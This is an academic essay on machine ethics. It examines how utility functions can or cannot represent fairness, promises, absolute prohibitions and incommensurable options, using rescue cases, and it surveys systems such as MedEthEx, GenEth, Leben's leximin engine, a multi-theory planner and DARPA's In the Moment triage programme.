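EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome of action a, P(o | a) is its probability and U(o) is its utility. If U is total welfare, the formula gives expected welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, utility can instead represent how strong the reasons are for bringing an outcome about, whatever those reasons are. An outcome can also include the act itself, who did it and why.

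Even two designers who care only about how many people survive can choose different utility functions. Suppose one rescue is certain to save ten people, and another has an even chance of saving 22 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected numbers of survivors are 10 and 11, so a machine chooses the gamble if U is the number of survivors. If U is the square root of that number, the expected utility is about 3.2 for the certain rescue and 2.3 for the gamble, so the machine chooses the certain rescue.

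In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences fit the expected utility formula. The usual modern version of their result has four conditions, called axioms, on how the agent ranks lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities.

Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if she prefers saving Sarah to saving Spooner, and saving Spooner to saving a dog, she prefers saving Sarah to saving the dog. Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. If she ranks Sarah's survival above Spooner's, and Spooner's above nobody's, there must be some chance of saving Sarah that she finds as good as saving Spooner for certain. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of something else doesn't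 reverse her preference between them. If she would rather steer towards Sarah than towards Spooner, she still would if her boat's engine had an even chance of failing at the dock.

If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. Continuity lets us measure it. Suppose the outcome where nobody survives has a utility of 0 and the outcome where Sarah survives has a utility of 1. If she considers a 25% chance of saving Sarah exactly as good as saving Spooner for certain, his survival has a utility of 0.25, and Sarah's counts four times as much.

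The theorem guarantees only consistency, so someone who always preferred more people to drown could satisfy every axiom. The theorem also starts from preferences the agent already has, so a designer who doesn't know how to rank a child's life against a promise can't use it to decide.

### Rewriting the two cars

To "consequentialise" a non-utilitarian moral view is to redescribe outcomes so that the view becomes an instruction to maximise some value. James Dreier's simple recipe from 1993 is to take the features of an action that a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence, though someone still has to decide how bad. Jennie Louise and Douglas Portmore later developed the idea. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) lists all three as claiming, or nearly claiming, that the recipe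 works for every moral theory.

Writing moral considerations into the utility function works for the film. The robot would save Sarah instead of Spooner if her survival counted more than about 4.1 times (0.45/0.11) as much as his. A designer could give a child's life a weight of 4.1 and an adult's a weight of 1.

The robot would apply that weight in every other rescue. If it could save either one child or four adults, and was certain to succeed either way, it would save the child. With five adults, it would save the adults. Many people who side with Spooner about the bridge would not accept this, so perhaps a child's life isn't worth more than an adult's and something else about the case favours Sarah.

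One candidate is Spooner's plea. The designer could count both lives equally but subtract a penalty whenever the robot goes to someone who has begged it to save a child instead. A penalty of 0.35 lives is just enough to send the robot to Sarah, since going to Spooner is then worth 0.10 and going to her 0.11. Both functions therefore give the same result at the bridge, but their results differ if both chances double, to 90% and 22%. The robot that gives children extra weight still goes to Sarah (0.902 against 0.90), while the robot with the penalty goes to Spooner (0.55 against 0.22). So a person who believes the robot should have saved Sarah has to know why she believes it before anyone can write that belief into a utility function.

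### A duty to one's own patient

Many doctors believe that they owe their own patients something they don't owe everybody. A designer might try to represent this with a penalty of ten life-years for each patient whose doctor abandons them. Suppose Ruth's surgeon could prevent two colleagues from abandoning one patient each, but only by abandoning Ruth, and that all three patients would suffer equally. Leaving Ruth scores higher under this function, because the penalty is twenty life-years for two abandoned patients and ten for one. Someone who believes in the duty will usually say that the surgeon should stay with Ruth.

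The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case like this, in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. The usual solution is agent-relative value, where the value of an outcome can depend on who is judging it. The surgeon's ranking heavily penalizes outcomes in which she abandons her patient, and her colleagues' rankings equally penalize outcomes in which they abandon theirs. Supporters say that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, which makes this more than a trick.

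Such rankings are easy to build into machines, since each robot can have its own function. But robots with different aims can hinder each other, as Parfit showed with parents who each give priority to their own child. Suppose that two medical robots are each responsible for one patient. Each could raise its own patient's chance of survival by 0.3 or the other's by 0.5, and each gives its own patient three times the weight. Each robot helps its own patient, because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 is more than 0.5, so each patient's chance rises by 0.3 when it could have risen by 0.5. A hospital could avoid this by letting the robots agree to swap patients, or by giving them all the same function, which would remove each robot's special duty to its own patient.

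### Brown's limits

Brown denies that agent-relative rankings consequentialise a moral theory. By his definition, a moral theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes such that, in every choice, the right actions are those with the highest-ranked outcomes. Different rankings for different people don't meet this condition. Combining them into one ranking doesn't help, because it would have to compare how good one outcome is relative to Ruth's surgeon with how good another is relative to her colleague. Nobody's choice depends on such a comparison, so many combined rankings would fit the same verdicts equally well. This is a good point about what consequentialism means, but it isn't a problem for a designer who only needs each robot to behave properly.

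Brown proves that his definition is equivalent to three conditions on a moral theory. Agent neutrality requires that people who face the same options have the same right actions. His "no moral dilemmas" condition requires that every choice contain at least one right action. The condition he calls dominance requires that if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the second is never right in any choice where the first is available.

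Absolute rules can violate the condition on dilemmas. Asimov's First Law, read strictly, violates it at the bridge, because the robot breaks the law whichever car it swims to. No complete ranking of a finite number of options can reproduce the verdict that every option is wrong, because at least one option always ranks top. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, in which every option ranks below some other option, but such a ranking is not transitive.

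Theories that require only doing fairly well break the dominance condition. Brown imagines one that permits any option with at least 80% as much welfare as the best available. If the options have 80, 100 and 120 units of welfare, the 80-unit option is wrong, since the cut-off is 96. If a 60-unit option replaces the 120-unit one, the cut-off falls to 80 and the 80-unit option becomes right, even though the 100-unit option is available in both cases. Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation also breaks the condition, since saving the fingers is wrong when a life is also at stake but right when the only alternative is to save the arms.

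Brown regards these limits as good news for consequentialists because they show that "maximise the good" is not an empty slogan. However, his model leaves out uncertainty, and some of the hardest cases for a rescue robot involve risk.

### Diamond's coin

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi combined expected utility with the principle that society should prefer one option to another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. He proved that the value of an option to society must then be a weighted sum of its expected utilities for individuals. If everyone counts equally, this looks very much like utilitarianism.

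Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theory in 1967. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, illustrates the objection with one kidney and two patients, A and B. Giving the kidney to either patient is worth 1 to that patient and 0 to the other, for a total of 1. Tossing a fair coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, also a total of 1. On Harsanyi's theory, the planner should therefore be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the kidney to A. Diamond preferred to toss the coin because it gives B a "fair shake".

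No choice of utilities can represent this preference as long as the outcomes are just "A gets the kidney" and "B gets the kidney". The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it cannot be higher than both. *Fairness and risk attitudes* explains the same problem by considering each way the coin could land. If it lands one way, A gets the kidney under both policies. If it lands the other way, B gets it under the fair policy and A under the unfair one, and an impartial planner thinks these are equally good. She therefore has no reason to prefer the fair policy's result whichever way the coin lands, but she still prefers the fair policy.

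John Broome's repair, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to count fairness as part of the outcome. "A gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "A gets the kidney and B never had a chance", because in the second B is treated unfairly. If that unfairness lowers the outcome's value by 0.1, giving A the kidney without a toss is worth 0.9 and tossing the coin is worth 1. The planner can then prefer the coin and satisfy all four axioms.

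The repair also prevents a practical fault. Mark Machina (1989) imagined a mother who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either. After the toss, the losing child can argue that the mother should toss again, since she still prefers tossing to handing over the treat. A robot with this preference and no record of the first toss might keep tossing while both patients died, much as Winfield's robot kept turning from one stand-in to the other. If the robot's description of the outcome includes the fact that A won a fair toss, the robot has no reason to toss again.

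One technical difficulty is that the theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over her outcomes, including one in which A is certain to get the kidney "after a fair toss". That lottery is impossible, because a toss that A is certain to win isn't fair.

A more serious worry is that any violation of the axioms might disappear if we divide outcomes finely enough. Broome's answer is that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Being denied a fair chance therefore counts as a difference, unlike the colour of the coin. This is reasonable, but it means the axioms rule nothing out until someone has made a moral judgement about which differences matter.

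*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* offers another solution by denying that an even chance of a good must be worth half as much as the good. If an even chance of the kidney is worth 0.55 to each patient, the toss is worth 1.1. This fits Diamond's preference without redescribing the outcomes, but it requires abandoning von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula.

The designer also has to decide how much weight to give fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, thinks a rescuer should save five people over one without tossing a coin, so the unfairness to the one must matter less than the two lives that a toss loses on average. In Lawlor's case of 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001, a toss loses half a life on average, so if tossing is right there, the unfairness to a million people must matter more than half a life. Together, these judgements allow the unfairness to each person to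 count for anything from half a millionth of a life to two lives, so they would hardly help someone who had to enter a number.

Some designers avoid the issue. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) exclude random choices from their planning software, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Diamond would have thought a random choice more acceptable than a fixed one in the kidney case.

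### Limbs, lives and a circle

The circular judgements that were a problem for limited aggregation have a shorter version, in which enough limbs outweigh a life, enough severe headaches outweigh those limbs, and a life outweighs any number of headaches. Because utilities are numbers, if U(limbs) is greater than U(life) and U(headaches) is greater than U(limbs), then U(headaches) must be greater than U(life), which contradicts the third judgement. This problem is simpler than Diamond's because it involves no probabilities.

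Redescribing the outcomes can remove the circle. "Curing the headaches when the rescuer could have saved a life" might be a much worse outcome than "curing the headaches when she could have saved some limbs". The three comparisons then involve six different outcomes, and any set of preferences between them is consistent. But the designer gets this consistency by making each choice unlike every other. A robot that had learned the value of curing headaches when limbs were at stake could not use it to work out their value when a life was at stake.

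A better repair caps the total weight of small harms. For example, a life could be worth 100 and each limb 12, so that nine limbs outweigh a life. The value of curing headaches could rise with their number, approaching 50 without reaching it. Enough headaches would then outweigh four limbs, which are worth 48, but no number of them could outweigh five limbs or a life. This removes the circle because headaches can never outweigh the nine limbs that outweigh a life.

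This keeps most of limited aggregation and gives up only the belief that enough headaches could outweigh any number of limbs. It also answers an objection that Kolker and colleagues make to utilitarian machines. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which does not match intuition. This objection applies to adding up harms linearly, not to using a single number. Oddly, though, the ceiling also means that when ten million people already have headaches, curing one more person's counts for almost nothing, although hers hurts just as much as theirs.

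### Infinite penalties

No amount of good can outweigh an absolute prohibition, so the obvious way to write one into a utility function is as an infinite penalty. Schroeder writes in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that an absolute rule against lying becomes, roughly, the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. The designer of a robot lifeboat might likewise set the utility of killing a swimmer at minus infinity.

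This works as long as the robot can predict the outcome of each action with certainty. In practice, a moving boat always has some chance of running someone over, and a boat that stays in harbour could break its mooring and do the same. Any probability above zero multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity. The robot therefore cannot rank its options, because a careful approach with a one-in-a-million risk scores the same as staying in harbour or a reckless approach with a one-in-two risk.

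Giving each action two scores restores a ranking. The robot first compares the risks of killing someone, and it considers how many people it could save only if those risks are equal. It would therefore choose a route that saves one person with a 1.0 in a million risk of killing someone over a route that saves a hundred with a 1.1 in a million risk. This breaks the continuity axiom, because the extra rescues can't make up for any increase in the risk of killing, however small. Real risks are hardly ever exactly equal, so the number of lives saved would almost never matter.

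The other natural idea is to accept a risk of violating the rule only if it is below some limit. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, tested this idea with two skiers, each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. On the theory they consider, this is right if he is trying to kill the group and absolutely forbidden if he doesn't know about the danger. If the limit is a 10% risk of killing an innocent skier, and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, shooting either one is acceptable. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%, so shooting both is forbidden. If a single bullet could hit both skiers, firing it would be wrong, even though shooting each of them separately would have been right.

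In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) finds the same difficulty in courts. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that requires complete certainty will never convict anyone, but if it accepts anything less and hears enough cases, it will almost certainly punish some innocent people.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. Each skier has a 6% risk of being innocent and killed, so shooting both is acceptable whether it takes one bullet or two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer objects that a rescuer would then have to expose many people to risks just below the limit, even if one of them was sure to suffer, rather than expose one person to a risk just above it.

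In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that any theory that sets a fixed limit on how risky an act may be will fail at least one of several plausible conditions, because acceptable risks can add up to a forbidden one. He argues that other forms of absolutism can meet the conditions, but only with unorthodox rules for choosing under risk.

A more orthodox solution is the ceiling that worked for headaches. In an example from the encyclopedia, the value of saving lives approaches 100 but never exceeds it as the number of people saved grows, and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. Saving any number of people could not justify a certain killing, but a large enough rescue could justify an almost 10% risk of killing someone innocent. This is probably closer to what sensible absolutists believe than an infinite penalty is. The drawback is that once a rescue is very large,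 the robot will give almost no weight to saving even more people.

### Neither better, worse nor equal

A rescuer can save either a 20-year-old student or a 50-year-old father whose three children are still at school. After careful thought, she concludes that neither rescue is better than the other. She then learns that rescuing the father would also save Helga's finger. She is glad about the finger but still doesn't think she must save the father. If the two rescues had been exactly equal, any small bonus would have settled the matter.

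Joseph Raz, Ruth Chang and others use examples like this to argue that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, in which case the completeness axiom fails. A single utility function cannot represent such a relation. If U(father) equals U(student), then U(father and finger) must be higher than U(student), and the rescuer should go to the father.

She may not know which rescue is better. Her uncertainty would then be too large for a finger to settle the choice, and an ordinary utility function could still describe the truth. That explanation fits many real choices, since rescuers know very little about the people they might save. It fits less well when she has all the facts and still cannot say what would show that one rescue was better. Broome thinks a third explanation is more likely, that "better" is a vague word, as "bald" is.

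If the gap is real, a designer can use a range of utility functions and treat one option as better only when every function ranks it higher. For example, the functions might weight Sarah's survival anywhere from three to six times Spooner's. At a weight of three, trying to save her is worth 0.33, less than the 0.45 for trying to save him, but at six it is worth 0.66. The rankings differ, so neither rescue is better. Raising Spooner's chance to 50% doesn't change this, just as a small improvement doesn't settle the choice in the rescuer's case. His chance would have to be above 66% for every function to rank his rescue higher.

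The robot still has to go to one of the cars. Brown argues that an option is among the best, and therefore permissible, if no other option is better. He compares this to a promise to show a visitor one of Britain's most impressive sights. A trip to Salisbury Cathedral keeps the promise if no sight is more impressive, even if nobody can say how the cathedral compares with Stonehenge.

That is sensible for one choice, but a series of such choices can lead to a worse outcome. The rescuer might set out to save the father and the finger, switch to the student, and then switch back to the father when it is too late to save the finger. Each switch was permissible, but she has saved only the father when she could have saved the finger too. She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up, but then her choice depends on her history as well as her options.

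### Is the framework empty?

With enough redescription of outcomes, a designer can represent many moral considerations in a utility function. Critics reply that this makes the framework empty, because it can be fitted to any verdict and so supports none. The encyclopedia's entry on consequentialising describes a mechanical method of ranking the outcome of every act that a theory permits above the outcome of every act it forbids. The ranking reproduces the theory's verdicts only because it was built from them.

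Seth Lazar accepts this and uses the method anyway. Moral theories often give clear verdicts about acts whose results are certain but offer little guidance about risk, and he wants to extend those verdicts to risky cases. The surgeon's promise shows how this can work. Operating on Daniel would gain two more life-years than operating on Ruth, and keeping a promise to Ruth is worth three life-years. If the surgeon is unsure whether she made the promise or only meant to, and p is the probability that she made it, keeping it has an expected value of 3p, so she should operate on Ruth when p is above two-thirds. Nobody has to enter that threshold separately, because it follows from the axioms and the value of a promise she is sure she made.

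This reply seems good when the designer fixes the function's terms in advance and then accepts, or at least takes seriously, what they imply about new cases. If she adds another term whenever she dislikes a result, the function only records her opinions. The weight of 4.1 for a child's life passed this test because it led to a conclusion about four adults that people could reject.

A utility function can guide planning without explaining why an act is right, but a moral theory should explain this. Critics such as W. D. Ross thought that if broken promises are bad, this is because breaking them is wrong, not the other way round. The surgeon owes Ruth the operation because Ruth relied on the surgeon's promise when she gave up a place in an ambulance. A penalty of three life-years for breaking the promise leads to the same operation but leaves out this reason. The penalty may correct the verdict,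 but it will not satisfy a critic who thinks the machine chose for the wrong reasons.

Some philosophers doubt that a utility function can always reproduce even the verdicts of a moral theory. Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) that neither Aristotelian virtue ethics nor Kantian ethics can be consequentialised. A sensitivity-based view raises a slightly different problem. A wise doctor's preferences might satisfy all four axioms, in which case, by the theorem, a utility function for them exists. But if McDowell and Dancy are right, the shortest statement of that function might be a list of every possible case with a number beside each, which no designer could use.

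The table sorts the considerations by what it takes to represent them.

| Consideration | Can one function represent it? | What this requires, or why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of survival, years left, health | Yes, as welfare | A measure of welfare and good estimates |
| Grief, fear and lost trust | Yes, as welfare | Counting everyone affected, not only those in danger |
| Caution about gambling with lives | Yes, as welfare | A curved function of welfare in place of the plain total |
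| A child's priority, Spooner's plea, a promise | Only with enriched outcomes | A weight that also gives acceptable verdicts elsewhere |
| The fairness of a coin toss | Only with enriched outcomes | A record of how the rescuer chose, not just of who survived |
| A duty to one's own patient | Only with enriched outcomes | A separate ranking for each agent |
| A very strict prohibition | Only with enriched outcomes | A large penalty and a ceiling on the good that rescues can do |
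| An absolute prohibition under risk | No | Infinite penalties make all options equal, and with two scores tiny differences in risk decide everything |
| Limited aggregation in its full form | No | The preferences are circular, or change with the options available |
| Dilemmas in which every option is wrong | No | Some option always comes top |
| Options neither better, worse nor equal | No | A range of functions can represent them, but gives no verdict when the functions disagree |

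## Building a machine that weighs more than welfare

A designer who knows how to represent a promise or a duty to one's own patient still has to decide how much it should matter, and then build a machine that acts on that decision. Some researchers asked ethicists to judge particular cases and had a program work out the principle behind their judgments. Others replaced utilitarianism with a different theory, let several theories compete, or copied a particular person's priorities.

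### Learning a principle from clear cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with utilitarianism because it already looked like arithmetic. Users of their program Jeremy, named after Bentham, entered how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, how long the feeling would last and how likely it was. The program multiplied these numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total.

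The Andersons decided that considering only welfare left out rights and justice, so they turned to W. D. Ross. He held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Each is binding unless another duty outweighs it in the case at hand. Ross left this weighing to judgement and gave no formula that a programmer could implement.

The Andersons built MedEthEx to try to fill this gap. The paper *MedEthEx* describes the program as an implementation of Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work on medical ethics. The program deals with one kind of problem, in which a patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. Each action gets a score from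 −2 to +2 for how far it satisfies or violates each duty.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. In one version he has an irrational fear of medicines, so his refusal is not fully autonomous. In another, he refuses because of religious beliefs he has held for years. The scores might look like this:

| Duty | Fearful patient: accept | Fearful patient: try again | Religious patient: accept | Religious patient: try again |
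|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | +1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Avoid harm | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Do good | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Sum | −3 | +3 | −2 | +3 |

A worker who only added up the scores would try again with both patients. Under the principle MedEthEx produced, the worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or give up a large benefit. The worker should therefore go back to the fearful patient but accept the religious patient's decision.

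The program found this principle by inductive logic programming, a way of deriving rules from examples. It compares two actions by subtracting one action's score from the other's on each duty. It starts with a rule so loose that it ranks any action above any other. When the rule gives the wrong answer in a training case, the program raises the minimum difference the rule requires on one or more duties. If the stricter rule then rejects an action that the ethicists preferred, the program adds an alternative condition that allows it.

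Anderson, Anderson and Armen reported in 2006 that the problem had 18 possible combinations of duties, and that four training cases were enough to produce a principle covering the rest. Four is few, although 18 is also a small number. Most of the moral difficulty is in assigning the scores, which a person has to do. A doctor must notice that a refusal comes from fear before she can enter +1 instead of +2. Someone who misses such things, like Blum's passenger who saw only a woman with bags, would enter the wrong score.

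The Andersons' later program, GenEth (2014), doesn't need a list of duties in advance. An ethicist describes cases and says which action is better in each. If two cases have the same scores but different verdicts, the program prompts the ethicist for a feature that distinguishes them and adds it to its list of relevant features. In a test, five ethicists agreed with its answers about 88% of the time.

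In one of GenEth's examples, a robot can take either of two paths to people trapped after a disaster. It should take the path to the larger group unless the people on the other path are in more immediate danger, or the path to the larger group would probably destroy the robot. A utilitarian could accept both exceptions, because people in less immediate danger can wait and an undamaged robot can save others later. The example therefore departs from maximizing expected welfare less than it first seems to.

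Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock defended the utilitarian side in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (2015). The Andersons had favoured Ross partly because his theory allows needed exceptions to any single rule. Lucas and Comstock reply that this assumes what the Andersons have to prove, because a utilitarian doesn't agree that the exceptions are needed. They argue that a machine may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means producing enough welfare but not necessarily the most possible. They have a point about the circularity, but someone would have to specify how much welfare is enough, and the verdicts of such a rule can change when an option that nobody chooses is added or removed, as Brown's 80% example showed.

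In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the Andersons limit the use of their method by recommending that humans stay involved where people disagree about the ethics. They also say that their machines are not full moral agents and that the designers and builders are to blame for what a machine does. The limit is sensible, but it rules out leaving the choice between Spooner and Sarah to a machine alone. The method learns its principle from cases that ethicists find clear, so the principle is least useful when they disagree about whom to save.

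### A neural network without principles

If Dancy is right that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles, a machine might learn it from examples without extracting a principle. Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how this works. Marcello Guarini tested the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006).

Guarini trained a small network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing them to die. Each description included a motive or a consequence, such as self-defence or making money, and a label marking the act as acceptable or unacceptable. Guarini gave the network no moral rules, but after training it could classify new cases. He concluded that some moral classification is possible without consulting principles.

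Guarini thought principles were harder to avoid when people revise their judgements. Suppose a man believes that he may leave a stranger to drown to save his wife, but not to save his business partner. If someone asks him why, he may answer that marriage creates a special obligation, or he may decide that one of his verdicts was wrong. Either way, he is asking whether a feature of the case counts for or against the act. Guarini argued that principles best explain this kind of revision.

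The experiment is a limited test of particularism. Guarini chose both the features and the labels, so the network's success shows that his own verdicts had a learnable pattern, but not that right acts in general do. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect right acts to have a pattern anyway. For a designer, the greater difficulty is that the network stores the pattern in the strengths of its connections, so a hospital couldn't easily read or challenge it.

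### Protecting the worst-off person first

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) objects to training machines on human judgements because the machines would also learn human prejudices. He prefers to start from a moral theory. His "ethics engine", modelled on chess programs, lists the people involved and the possible actions, and predicts how each action would change each person's share of primary goods. Primary goods are things anyone would want, such as life, health, opportunity and essential resources. The engine then chooses between the actions using the leximin rule.

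Leximin picks the action whose worst result for anyone is least bad. If two actions tie, it compares their next-worst results. In one of Leben's examples, three actions change two people's scores by −9 and −30, by 21 and 14, or by 14 and 25. The last two actions tie because the smaller gain is 14 in both. Leximin then compares the larger gains, 21 and 25, and picks the last action.

The theory behind the rule comes from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Harsanyi thought that a self-interested person would assume an equal chance of being anyone and so maximise expected welfare. Leben answers that if people don't know how many others are in each position either, they can't calculate their chances and should guard against the worst outcome. The choice of principle therefore depends on how much the choosers are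 allowed to know. Someone designing a rule for rescues has no obvious reason to ignore how many people are in danger when the robot can count them.

In one of Leben's rescue cases, a robot can first help either one sick person or two healthy people, and whoever waits becomes less likely to survive. The table gives the drop in the chance of survival in percentage points.

| Whom the robot helps first | Loss to the sick person | Loss to each healthy person | Worst loss | Total loss |
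|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sick person | 0 | 50 | **50** | 100 |
| The two healthy people | 80 | 0 | 80 | **80** |

A robot that maximised the expected number of survivors would help the healthy people first and save 0.2 more lives on average. Leben's robot helps the sick person first. It would do the same if there were a thousand healthy people, even though about 500 of them would then die, because no one else would lose more than 50 points. Under leximin, the size of a group matters only when the losses are equal, and then the robot saves the larger group, as Kamm and Scanlon wanted.

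Leben measures losses from each person's earlier state, so his rule doesn't always favour the sickest. If a sick person would lose 30 points by waiting, because he had little chance to begin with, and a healthy person would lose 99, leximin gives priority to the healthy person. Leben accepts that this could mean letting an indefinite number of sick people die to save one younger, healthier person. Disabled people therefore have even more reason to object to his rule than to QALYs, under which enough people in poor health can outweigh one person in good health.

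Leben discusses the rescue in *I, Robot* without working through the numbers. The result depends on how losses are measured. In chances of survival, whoever the robot leaves behind loses 100 percentage points, while Spooner loses 55 if it goes to him and Sarah loses 89 if it goes to her. The worst losses tie at 100, so the smaller remaining loss favours Spooner. But suppose losses are measured in expected years of life, and Spooner has 45 years left and Sarah has 70. If the robot goes to Spooner, Sarah loses all 70 years. If it goes to Sarah, she loses 62.3 expected years and Spooner loses 45. The worst loss is smaller if the robot goes to Sarah, so it should go to her, although expected life-years saved favour Spooner by 20.3 to 7.7.

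Spooner wanted this verdict, but leximin reaches it too readily. If Sarah's chance of survival were one in ten thousand, leximin would still send the robot to her, even though this would reduce her expected loss only from 70 years to 69.993. Leben is wary of weighting survival by years of healthy life. He thinks his theory can justify doing so, but that it might be politically riskier than using survival chances alone.

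In Leben's design, a robot should check its estimates with the people affected when there is time, and it must respect an explicit refusal of treatment. A robot built this way might have treated Spooner's shouts as a refusal. Promises and relationships are harder to include, because Leben wants the engine to ignore most social facts about people. The surgeon's promise to Ruth would matter only if breaking it meant that somebody lost health or another primary good.

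Leben also criticises theories on which people should be virtuous or caring. He thinks trying to program a caring machine shows how little practical guidance these theories give. McDowell could agree that nobody can write a program for kindness but deny that this counts against being kind. That would be a reasonable answer for a person, but the robot's designer would still not know what to program.

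### Planning with several moral theories

Kolker and colleagues use a planner that keeps a separate entry for each moral consideration in a list called a worth-vector, rather than converting them all into the same unit. Expected deaths can be a number, while "this plan involves stealing" can be true or false.

In their example, a diabetic man called Hal has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In the simplest version, a delivery will arrive in two hours and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death is scored as −10, waiting has an expected value of −8.4 and stealing has −5. A utilitarian theory therefore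 favours stealing, while a theory that forbids any chance of theft favours waiting.

The people responsible for the machine can rank the theories. If they put utilitarianism first, Hal steals the insulin, and if they put the ban first, he waits. If they rank the theories equally, the planner uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

The planner considers every way that each plan could end and checks whether someone looking back from that ending could fairly criticise the plan. A criticism counts only if, under one of the theories, another plan could have ended better and also had a better expected outcome at the time of the choice. The planner weights the criticisms by how likely each ending is and chooses the plan with the lowest total. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a company that can either make a beauty product or research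 a drug with an even chance of saving lives. People could fairly criticise the company for giving up the chance to save lives if it made the beauty product, but not for trying the research if it failed.

If expected welfare is the only moral theory the planner uses, there are no valid grounds for criticising the plan that maximises it, because no other plan was expected to do better. The planner would send the robot to Spooner even though he might die and Sarah might have lived. Looking back from imagined outcomes therefore changes the choice only if the designer has included another moral theory. The procedure resembles regret, but it is a calculation made before acting and requires no feeling.

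In a larger version of the test, Hal acts in ten-minute steps, might be arrested and can leave money for Carla. One theory counted only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. When the two ranked equally, the planner had Hal steal, because his life was at greater risk. Adding an equally ranked ban on stealing didn't change the plan, but it raised the plan's criticism score from 0.109 to 0.237. When Carla's welfare ranked first, Hal had to stay at home, because any risk to her was unacceptable. When a theory allowed theft with compensation, Hal left Carla the larger of the two possible sums.

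The score helps someone reviewing the machine by showing both which plan won and that it was morally doubtful. But ranking one theory above another brings back the problem with absolute prohibitions, where a tiny risk on one side outweighs any benefit on the other. If the theories are ranked equally, the procedure considers how likely a criticism is but not how serious, so failing to save one more person can count for as much as failing to save a hundred. The researchers expect the time and memory required to grow exponentially, and recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

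### DARPA's In the Moment programme

In 2022 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called In the Moment. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, says it aims to build battlefield triage systems that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people. These attributes are measured tendencies in how someone chooses, such as how much they weigh a patient's blame for an injury. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the machine.

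Its researchers start from the fact that experienced medics disagree about some patients. They measure a medic's attributes and try to make a machine choose as that medic would, without trying to find out which medic is right.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tried this with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions and make choices in words. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes.

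| Attribute | Scenarios | What a person with a high score does |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 3 | Keeps to the rules even when this seems to waste time |
| Fairness | 6 | Treats people the same whatever their group, identity or past actions |
| Risk aversion | 8 | Accepts a somewhat lower expected result for a narrower range of results |
| Continuing care | 12 | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones |
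| Moral desert | 12 | Favours people with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others |
| Utilitarianism | 21 | Tries to save the most people, even if some patients get less care |

Several disagreements between moral theories appear here as differences in personality. Fairness and moral desert contradict each other, because the first ignores a patient's past actions and the second rewards them. Utilitarianism is listed as one tendency among six, although utilitarians take it to determine how much the other five should matter. As Kahane argued about trolley cases, a person can also want to save the most people in an emergency without being a utilitarian.

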